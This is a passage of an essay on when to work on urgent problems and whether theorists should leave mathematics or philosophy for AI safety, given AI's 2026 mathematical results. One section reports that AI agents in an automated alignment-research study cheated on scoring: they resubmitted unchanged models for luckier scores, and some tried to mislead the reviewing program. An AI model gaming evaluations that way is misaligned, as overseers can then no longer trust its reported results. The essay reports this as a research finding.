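There are still several reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. A researcher who trains early has more years to use what she has learned. Effort can also produce more effort, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people at the start could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can begin. He was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business had lead times of only a couple of years.

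Ord guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or that wins academic respect for the subject. He advised putting more effort into direction, training and growth over the next decade, and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that. That first decade ended in 2024, so on his schedule the balance should already be shifting toward specific risks. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), though, he thought the deadline may not be close, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any intellectual task people can, is quite possibly more than a decade away.

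Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to do more of the research immediately: only people who are already alive and working can help with a danger that arrives in ten years, while many people will have had time to work on one that arrives in fifty. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compared safety work that would help if human-level AI came within twenty years with work that would help if it came in the fifty years after that.

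He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. It might take a hundred years of work or a hundred thousand. In that case, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, and one extra year of work adds less and less as the total grows. If r is the total effort a problem will receive before its deadline, the value of an extra unit is proportional to 1/r. The value of work for the early scenario, divided by the value of work for the late one, is then

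(p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁),

where 1 stands for the early scenario and 2 for the late one, p is the probability of the scenario, and n measures how relevant today's work would turn out to be.

The median estimates from researchers at the institute were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if it was aimed at the early scenario, even though that scenario was less likely.

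Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth. If work on a problem attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially, then 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date, and a distant deadline is no longer a disadvantage. The comparison then depends on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The median estimate was three times as much for the late one. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so on this estimate work for the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

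He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the early scenario. Even that may be too strong, since only eight people estimated the probabilities and only five estimated each of the other quantities. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every quantity and 153 with the highest. These figures don't affect the argument that only people alive now can meet an early deadline, but they do affect how much weight it should get.

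Acting on it is also demanding. Cotton-Barratt noted that if an early arrival has a probability of 1%, then in most of the other 99 cases, assigning it even 1% will look foolish in hindsight. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. This is easier to accept when people divide the scenarios among themselves. Ord recommends something similar in *Broad Timelines*. He argues that nobody can know when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape people's joint portfolio of work.

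### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's comparison between dangerous AI and overpopulation on Mars is an extreme example of nearsightedness. When he made it in 2015, he thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, citing machine translation as evidence. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on almost every text available in both languages, yet they were far worse than human translators who had seen a fraction of that text.

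One reader of *Superintelligence 29* found this position fairly reasonable for technical work but objected to the analogy. Overpopulation on Mars would have obvious signs, whereas work on AI safety could become feasible without anybody noticing, and perhaps only when it was already too late. The reader suggested that sceptics should say in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI passing some test of human-like performance, or experts estimating that such AI is less than a certain number of years away.

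In 2015 Ng thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. In February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he expected AGI to take decades. These are estimates of different things, since an AI could match people at every intellectual task without ever turning against them. But decades is roughly the length of a research career. Unlike overpopulation on Mars, AGI might arrive before a young mathematician retires, so she could reasonably prepare for it.

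*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" for checking whether anyone has built AGI. The test resembles the trigger the reader had asked for eleven years earlier, but it would come too late as a signal to begin safety work. That work may take years, and it ought to be finished by the time a system passes the test. A better trigger would be the point at which existing systems resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for lessons from one to apply to the other. People will disagree about when that is, which was the reader's original worry.

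### Sorting four problems

The Riemann hypothesis looks like the easiest of the four problems to classify, because it is hard to name a decision that depends on a proof and that people must make by a certain date. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it is still one of the most famous unproved statements in mathematics. It is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given point stays very close to the value given by a known formula.

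Mathematicians have also found ways to manage without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They have proved many theorems that assume it, so much of what would follow from a proof is already known provisionally. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to work if a more general version of the hypothesis holds. People who needed large primes for encryption did not have to wait for a proof, because they could use similar tests with a tiny chance of error. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that needs no unproved assumption.

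MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics more than subjects that depend on slow or expensive experiments, which would reduce the maximum time anyone could gain by working on the hypothesis now. The methods invented to prove it may well be worth more than the proof, but they make the problem urgent only if people need them soon.

A theory of which systems are conscious would let people tell whether any given animal or machine has experiences. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they are sentient, while lawmakers decide whether to protect the systems' welfare and whether to let them own property or vote. These early decisions could last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to the treatment of factory-farmed chickens, which are bred to grow as fast as possible and have no say in the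 matter.

The dispute is over whether anyone has a reasonable approach to the problem. Researchers do not agree on the criteria for consciousness even in animals, and commercial pressure may make machines harder to study. Customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners will have reasons to train their systems to deny having any, so a system's reports about itself will be poor evidence. Even a complete theory would leave ethical questions open. If thousands of nearly identical copies of a mind are conscious, lawmakers must still decide how to count their interests, because giving each copy a vote would give power to whichever mind copied itself fastest.

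By the deadline, lawmakers will need some way to act while they are unsure, such as a rule about which systems to protect and how much to give up to protect them. They may not need a full theory of consciousness by then. Philosophers and lawyers could make progress on the rule without the theory, which people have failed to find for centuries. The case for urgency is therefore stronger for the rule than for the theory, though a theorist who thinks she has a new way to test for consciousness would have good reason to disagree.

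A proof that an AI system stays within set limits would show that it never does certain things, whatever inputs it receives. Computer scientists have proved similar theorems about ordinary software, including in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. A large neural network is much harder to reason about because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from instructions written by a programmer.

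This problem has the clearest deadline of the four, since people want the proof before they let the system act, but they can still disagree about when to do the work. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that until AGI exists, researchers do not know its algorithms or architecture, which limits what they can test or verify. He expects a burst of safety progress once they have the real system to examine. If he is right, a proof about today's systems may not apply to AGI, and most of the work should wait. But he expects the fastest part of that burst to last only weeks or months. If the proof needs a new branch of mathematics that has to be built in stages, researchers must build most of it before the burst begins.

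AI might also find the proof. A computer can check a fully formal proof line by line, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. But people would still have to decide what the theorem should state. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional, someone must already have decided how confident the AI must be that it is before refusing. A proof that the AI respects its limits is of little use if the limits are wrong, and choosing those limits and stating them precisely is harder to hand over to AI than finding the proof.

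Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its questions is whether a world of ten billion happy people is better than a world of five billion who are equally happy. Philosophers have argued about such questions for decades without a deadline. In *Choosing the criteria for choosing*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how one could arise. If the builders of a superintelligence had to give it a permanent goal, they would first have to settle many such questions. Even if they were sure that only pleasure is good, they would need to know whether two exact copies of a pleasant brain state are worth twice as much as one, and how to add up value in an infinite population. Bostrom thinks a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

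He concludes that builders should avoid having to answer these questions. They would instead give the machine an abstract standard and let it work out what the standard implies, an approach he calls indirect normativity. His main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who proposed that the machine should do what humanity would wish if people knew more and had thought further, and should act only where those wishes broadly agree. Builders could then leave population ethics for a better thinker to work out later.

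Yet the builders would still have to decide whose wishes to include, and the candidates include people not yet born, animals and digital minds. Bostrom suggests starting with the adults alive at the time and letting their improved wishes determine whether to include anyone else. That may work, but it is not neutral, because if those adults would care little about future people even after long reflection, future people would have no say in correcting them. Someone who wants to defer population ethics must therefore either show that the starting group makes little difference or do some population ethics now.

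### Moving the deadline

Population ethics also affects the earlier decision of when to launch a superintelligence. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted all future people equally and found that a delay of millions of years would be worth accepting for a small reduction in existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only people who are alive now, and the acceptable delay shrinks to months or years.

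He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

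Delaying the launch allows time to make it safer, so the question is how long to wait. Suppose the risk from launching now is 20% and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. With 40 years of life expectancy, about 2.5% of people die in a year of waiting, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch. The first year of waiting therefore deprives 2% of the population of long lives, but it is worthwhile because it lowers the risk by four percentage points. In the fourth year, the risk would fall only from 10.2% to 8.2%, while about 2.2% of the population would lose long lives, so the best time to launch is after three years. Bostrom's fuller calculations mostly give delays of less than ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed, or very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little.

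Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists, so he often finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. These results depend heavily on leaving out future generations, a subject he says he has left for later work.

Others want to delay the deadline much further. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

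If everyone postpones the launch by a year and research continues, researchers have an extra year for every problem they must solve before it, while one mathematician's work might bring one answer forward by that much. Someone who could help negotiate a well-designed pause might therefore do more for the urgent problems than someone who works on any of them, though few mathematicians are likely to be in that position.

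A longer pause would also change which problems are worth choosing. A few months with a finished system would help people test it, but would do little for a theory that takes twenty years to build. Several decades would be long enough to build that theory, and would give many more people time to work on it. Cotton-Barratt's argument still applies to a theorist who cannot tell which of these will happen, because others can take up the slow problems later if there is a long pause, but only people who have already started can help if there isn't.

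## Leaving the other problems to more capable successors

Putting off a problem does little harm if somebody more capable will soon solve it. Bostrom had little direct evidence for this forecast when he made it in 2014. By the end of 2026, AI systems had produced proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. How far this supports his argument depends on how soon AI would solve the particular problem someone is thinking of leaving, and on whether people could rely on the answer.

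### How long to wait

Sandberg's example of a six-year calculation that finishes sooner if it starts two years late has a general solution. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked it out in 1999, in two days by their own account. Suppose a job would take N years on today's computers and that computers double in speed every D years. Someone who waits s years and then buys a computer finishes after

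s + N × 2^(−s/D)

years. A longer wait increases the first term and reduces the second. At the start, each month of waiting shortens the run by N × ln 2 / D months, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore pays if N is greater than D / ln 2, and the best wait is

(D / ln 2) × ln(N × ln 2 / D).

Gottbrath and colleagues set D at 18 months, a common figure for Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available at a given price doubles at regular intervals. The threshold is then 26 months, and anyone with a shorter job should start at once. Someone with a ten-year job should wait 3.3 years, buy a computer 4.6 times as fast, and finish after a total of 5.5 years. She could even wait until only 38 days of the ten years were left, buy a computer then, and still finish at the same time as a colleague who had started immediately.

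Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, did a similar calculation for a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. If travellers leave too early, a faster ship will overtake them. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), with growth of 1.4% a year they should leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. These figures fit the computing formula if the available energy grows by 1.4% a year and speed rises with its square root. On those assumptions, a ship that left today would take about 12,000 years to arrive.

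Kennedy's main concern was that people might never leave, because they could always expect a faster ship later. His calculation shows that this would be a mistake, because after the best departure date each year of delay saves less than a year of travel. He also warned that leaving earlier may be better if growth changes. *Simulations: the dark side* (2012) makes the same point about computers, since Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If progress stopped the day someone began her 3.3-year wait, her ten-year job would take 13.3 years, including the wait.

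The comparison with human research fails in several ways. Gottbrath and colleagues assume that people buy one computer and keep it until the job is done. A mathematician who starts on a theorem today can use whatever AI appears next year and keep her partial results, so starting early doesn't delay her proof. Her reason to leave the theorem alone is that she could do something more valuable with those years, whereas the astronomer at the beach gives up nothing.

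An astronomer also knows roughly how long her calculation will take, and can look up how fast computers have been improving. Nobody knows how many years a famous conjecture will take to resolve, and AI's ability to prove theorems has not improved smoothly enough for anyone to calculate the best date to start.

Computers also get faster whether or not astronomers use them, but AI depends partly on what mathematicians have already done. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, says the systems behind recent results draw on a vast body of published mathematics. If every mathematician had stopped work in 2014 to wait for AI, the AI of 2026 would have had less to draw on. Bostrom's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it concerns only a few people at the margin, and the rest would go on publishing.

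### A proof in year four

Suppose a researcher would prove a theorem in year 4, and without AI somebody else would prove it in year 20. Her work brings the proof forward by 16 years. If AI would prove it in year 6, her work brings it forward by only two. If the theorem is worth $5 million a year, the value of her four years of work falls from $80 million to $10 million.

The time gained is the earlier of the two rival dates minus her own, or zero if a rival gets there first:

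| AI would prove it in | First proof without her | Time she gains |
|---|---|---|
| year 3 | year 3 | none |
| year 6 | year 6 | 2 years |
| year 12 | year 12 | 8 years |
| year 30 | year 20 | 16 years |

If AI would not prove the theorem until year 30, AI makes no difference to her choice, because other people would have proved it in year 20. She should then judge the theorem as she would have in 1950.

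She won't know when AI will prove the theorem, and using an average date would mislead her. Suppose she would prove it in year 4, other people would prove it in year 20, and AI is equally likely to prove it in year 6 or year 30. The average date for AI is year 18, which suggests a gain of 14 years. In fact she gains two years in one case and 16 in the other, an average of nine. An early AI proof greatly reduces her gain, but a late one can't raise it above 16 years, because other people would prove the theorem in year 20 anyway.

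How much time a mathematician gains by proving a theorem depends on when AI would otherwise prove it, which may be long after AI becomes able to. Somebody has to ask the question and pay for the computing. People will do that quickly for a famous conjecture, but perhaps never for a question only one specialist has thought of. A mathematician who is good at inventing questions may therefore gain more time by staying in mathematics than one who is good at solving well-known problems, even if the second has won more prizes.

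### What AI proved in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more and conjectured that no arrangement gives many more than that. Specifically, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

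In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's arrangement in almost 80 years, so the model may have brought the answer forward by decades.

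Pagel reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used AI to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Most mathematicians had expected it to be true. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten long-open problems. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent human work without proper citation. This makes it harder to judge how much earlier the results came, because people who already had the central idea might soon have finished the proof themselves.

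On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant. Those results cover roughly one problem in eleven, and some are only partial solutions. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. A mathematician could thus lose her lead within an afternoon if her problem is at the edge of what AI can do, or may keep it for years if it isn't, and she can't tell from the success rate which kind of problem she has.

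About half the results were also released without full verification, and some manuscripts contained errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper, on which the other two depended, and adds that OpenAI corrected 14 more. Three withdrawals are a small share of 722, but they reflect only errors found within a day.

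The Riemann hypothesis used to be a standard example of a problem that might go unsolved for generations. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proved the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one that resembled it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

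Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and found no errors. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he notes that the proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis for a family of functions named after Dirichlet. He is writing an explanation for human readers, but his 265-page draft still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

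In August, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had improved a result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been a fair description of the August result, but a number theorist who read it and then planned four years of work on the hypothesis would have lost all her expected gain by November.

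With Claude's help, Pagel counted solutions to famous open problems on a Wikipedia list. People had solved about three a year from 2015 to 2025, with no stated use of AI. In 2026 there were 13 claimed solutions, all with AI. A few of these claims are recent and still need checking, and AI companies will look to a list of famous problems for impressive results. Even so, publicity alone can't easily explain a fourfold increase in one year.

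Most of these successes don't show AI replacing mathematicians entirely. Pagel describes a division of labour in which a person frames the question and steers while AI systems try many approaches in parallel. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The successors who take over a deferred problem are now often mathematicians with better tools. Someone who stays in mathematics could be one of them, but unless she works at a company with a model nobody else can use, her rivals will have the same tools, which makes her more replaceable on well-known problems than before.

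### Problems that a computer cannot check

The mathematical successes all involve precisely stated questions and proofs that are either valid or not. Much of the work that Bostrom wants to postpone is philosophy, which has neither advantage, so evidence about theorems is less informative there.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on less precise questions. They took the central research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a long series of actions, along with six days, $3,000 to run the underlying model and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

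The agents wrote and ran all the code without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with ideas similar to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have changed the research.

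Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the agents broke explicit instructions, including the length limit, which is hard to attribute to grader bias. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different company's model and saw almost all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which might do better, given what happened in mathematics between August and November.

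A mathematician with 45 years' experience makes a related argument in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*. In the mid-2000s, researchers invented compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. He thinks AI could have sped up this work but probably couldn't have done it alone, because the researchers first had to ask the right question. Nobody has tested this, but it suggests that in theoretical research, people should be slowest to hand over the choice of fruitful questions, which is a large part of what the best theorists do.

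Philosophy resembles the successes even less than either example does. If an AI system produced a 300-page argument that mathematical objects don't exist, no program could check it, and philosophers would disagree about whether it had settled anything. Bostrom could reply that he means successors far more capable than today's systems. A superintelligence might recognise a good philosophical argument much better than people do, and explain it well enough to convince them. The general growth in AI ability gives this forecast some support, but the successes with Lean give it almost none.

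Forecasts of when AI will surpass human researchers range from Tsimerman's two years to the decades that Ng expects before AGI. They differ partly because they forecast different things. AI that proves most well-stated theorems could arrive long before AI that can do any intellectual task, and developments in 2026 suggest that it will.

The gap between theorem-proving AI and superintelligence matters because superintelligence sets the deadline for urgent work. A number theorist loses little by leaving her field now, however long the gap is. But if it is ten years, she has time to learn a new subject before the deadline, while if it is only a year or two, she may not be ready to help before it is too late. People who think AGI is far off can therefore accept that her theorems are now worth less and still deny that she has to hurry.

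AI may instead improve quickly at everything with a checkable answer and slowly at everything else. Mathematicians would then have good reason to move to problems where an earlier solution matters more, but metaphysicians would have less, since no successor would soon take over their questions.

### If AI can do safety research too

A mathematician who moves into AI safety may find that AI soon does her new job too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways language models misbehave, such as deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. They ran teams of five AI agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents could see and build on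 each other's results, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

The score measured how far a method moved the model from its original behaviour toward perfect behaviour on several tests. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods worked on all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and most of the gains carried over to larger models.

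For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years in the field took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents running for that long cost roughly $130, excluding the hardware for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

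The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas. But any company can give agents hundreds of attempts, so agents would have this advantage in real work too.

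In an early trial on a much larger system, they had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepare training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only those failures, so the scores don't show that Sonnet 5 did nearly all the work of making the model safe.

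Whether automated research removes the reason to change fields depends on the deadline. Suppose a company needs a method for controlling a powerful system by year 8, and a mathematician who changes fields would find it in year 5. If automated researchers would find it in year 7, the company meets the deadline without her, but if they would find it in year 9, it meets the deadline only because of her work. If there is a 70% chance that they would be in time, her work raises the probability of success by 30 percentage points. That could still be worth far more than proving a theorem two years early.

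For failures that people can already measure well, the study is good evidence that newcomers shouldn't spend their careers inventing fixes, but somebody must still decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure may be too new or too rare to have a test, and then the agents have nothing to improve. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, which makes every attempt slow and expensive. They worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, where useful feedback is easier to get.

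They also cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that automation is more dangerous where people have to judge the research themselves, because flawed human judgement can let mistakes through. Even with automatic scoring, monitoring found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals.

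People therefore have to learn how to check automated safety research before they depend on it. A theorist might work out what evidence would show that a system is safe when nobody can test it directly, or how a weaker system could supervise a stronger one. This work has an earlier deadline than safety research as a whole. Once companies rely on automated researchers to make their next system safe, an unreliable one could pass its faults on to that system, and better methods of checking might arrive too late.

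Automation thus shortens the period in which a newcomer is useful and narrows her options. If she needs three years to retrain and automated researchers will take over the new topic in two, she shouldn't switch. But on the same forecast, automated researchers would soon prove most of her theorems too, so it doesn't follow that she should stay in mathematics for the sake of her results. She might do better to choose a topic close to what she already knows, or to help in a way that needs no new research skill. She may also reasonably stay in mathematics because she enjoys it.

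### Successors whom people can trust

The successors to whom Bostrom would leave the other problems have to be trustworthy as well as able. A superintelligence could answer every open question in philosophy and still be a terrible thing to have built. The urgent work is meant to ensure that the successors are worth waiting for, so his argument for postponing other work partly assumes that the urgent work succeeds.

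Delegating mathematics to an AI requires less trust than delegating most other work. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof as if its source might be hostile. They ran the checks on a plain copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files couldn't affect. Two of the checking programs have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false theorem, given the usual foundations of mathematics. The checks didn't depend on Claude's honesty, so a mathematician can leave a theorem to a system she wouldn't trust with other work.

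She still has to know which theorem the system has proved and how the accompanying paper relates to it. In September OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. In October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

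The owner of a successor can also withhold its answers. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered what to do with it. They sensibly want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, but a company or government could keep answers private for worse reasons and for much longer. In the theorem example, if AI finds a proof in year 6 and its owner never shares it, other people must still wait until year 20. A researcher who proves the theorem in year 4 then gives them the proof 16 years earlier, as in the original example.

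The danger of a catastrophe adds little to the practical value of proving a theorem now, even though a hostile superintelligence won't finish anybody's research. Suppose a researcher proves a theorem in year 4 and superintelligence arrives in year 6. If it kills everyone, she has given people two years of the theorem's use. If it is safe and would have proved the theorem at once, she has also given them two years of use they would otherwise have lacked. The chance of a catastrophe affects the value of safety work far more than it affects the value of her proof.

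The calculation is different for philosophers who want humanity to find the answer to a question at least once, no matter how long people have it. Bostrom tells them to help a capable successor arrive safely. Suppose the successor has an 80% chance of arriving safely and will answer the question if it does. A philosopher who keeps working on the question has a 5% chance of answering it herself. Her answer adds something only in the 20% of cases where the successor doesn't arrive safely, so her work raises the probability that humanity ever has the answer by one percentage point. To match that by working on the successor's safe arrival instead, she would have to raise its chance from 80% to 81%, which is probably beyond any individual.

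On these figures, she should stay if she cares only about that question. But a safe successor would answer many others too. If she cares equally about a thousand questions, raising the chance of a safe successor by just a thousandth of a percentage point would do as much for them as staying would. Bostrom's advice is therefore much better suited to someone who wants philosophy as a whole to succeed than to someone who has spent her life on one problem and wants to see it solved.

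## Whether leading researchers can change problems

Bostrom's argument requires that some of the best theoretical minds could do useful work on problems they have never studied. In a 2014 online discussion of the passage, one reader thought Bostrom went wrong here by treating work on the eternal questions and work on the safe arrival of superintelligence as interchangeable. Bostrom does compare what a medallist achieved with what "a world-class mathematical mind" could have achieved elsewhere, and he never argues that such a mind would be world-class elsewhere too.

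A great topologist who would achieve nothing in AI safety should stay in topology. If she would achieve something there, but less than in topology, whether she should move depends on how much less, and on how much more the new work matters. Economists have measured some of what researchers lose by changing topic, though not for moves into AI safety.

### What a change of topic costs

The pivot penalty is the loss of impact when researchers move away from their earlier topics. Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and four colleagues measured it across millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals its authors had cited in their recent work. A paper that drew on the same mix of journals scored 0, and one that drew on none of them scored 1. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors'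 earlier work were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the papers furthest from it.

The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Some people change topic because their old work is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill, Stein and their colleagues therefore also studied sudden events that pushed many researchers out of a topic or drew them into one, including the COVID-19 pandemic. Papers on COVID-19 were cited far more than other papers, but among them, impact was lower the further researchers had moved from their earlier work.

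The pandemic resembles the situation Bostrom has in mind, since an urgent problem appeared and researchers from distant fields turned to it. The outsiders did worse than the virologists, but an outsider deciding whether to help should compare her new work with her old work. Even a weak COVID-19 paper may have been more useful than a good paper on a subject that could wait, though it may have been useless if the virologists would have published the same result a week later.

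The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, published an evaluation of the study before it appeared in *Nature*. The evaluator praised the study's data and breadth but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards. If work in an unfamiliar area takes longer to find readers, early citation counts will make it look worse than it is. The evaluator also questioned using journals to measure how far a researcher had moved, when fields might have been a better measure. A mathematician who took up a completely different problem but cited the same journals would be counted as having hardly moved.

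*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a similar penalty among applicants for doctoral places, who have little in the way of contacts or reputation to lose, so losing these probably doesn't fully explain the penalty for established scientists. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, which suggests that much of it came from doubts that a trusted insider could settle. But the applicants who changed discipline and got in were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A Fields medallist would have no trouble persuading people in a new discipline to accept her, but she would still lack training in it.

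Funders who want researchers to change direction also have to pay for it. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes publishes requests for applications, which set aside money for a named topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how scientists trade off money against staying close to their existing work. In a draft abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract describes the switching costs as large but gives no figure.

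The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that more money made scientists somewhat more likely to apply, but that similarity to their past research mattered far more. Most scientists ignored requests that didn't closely match the work they were already doing. The effect of being in the top 1% for similarity was about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

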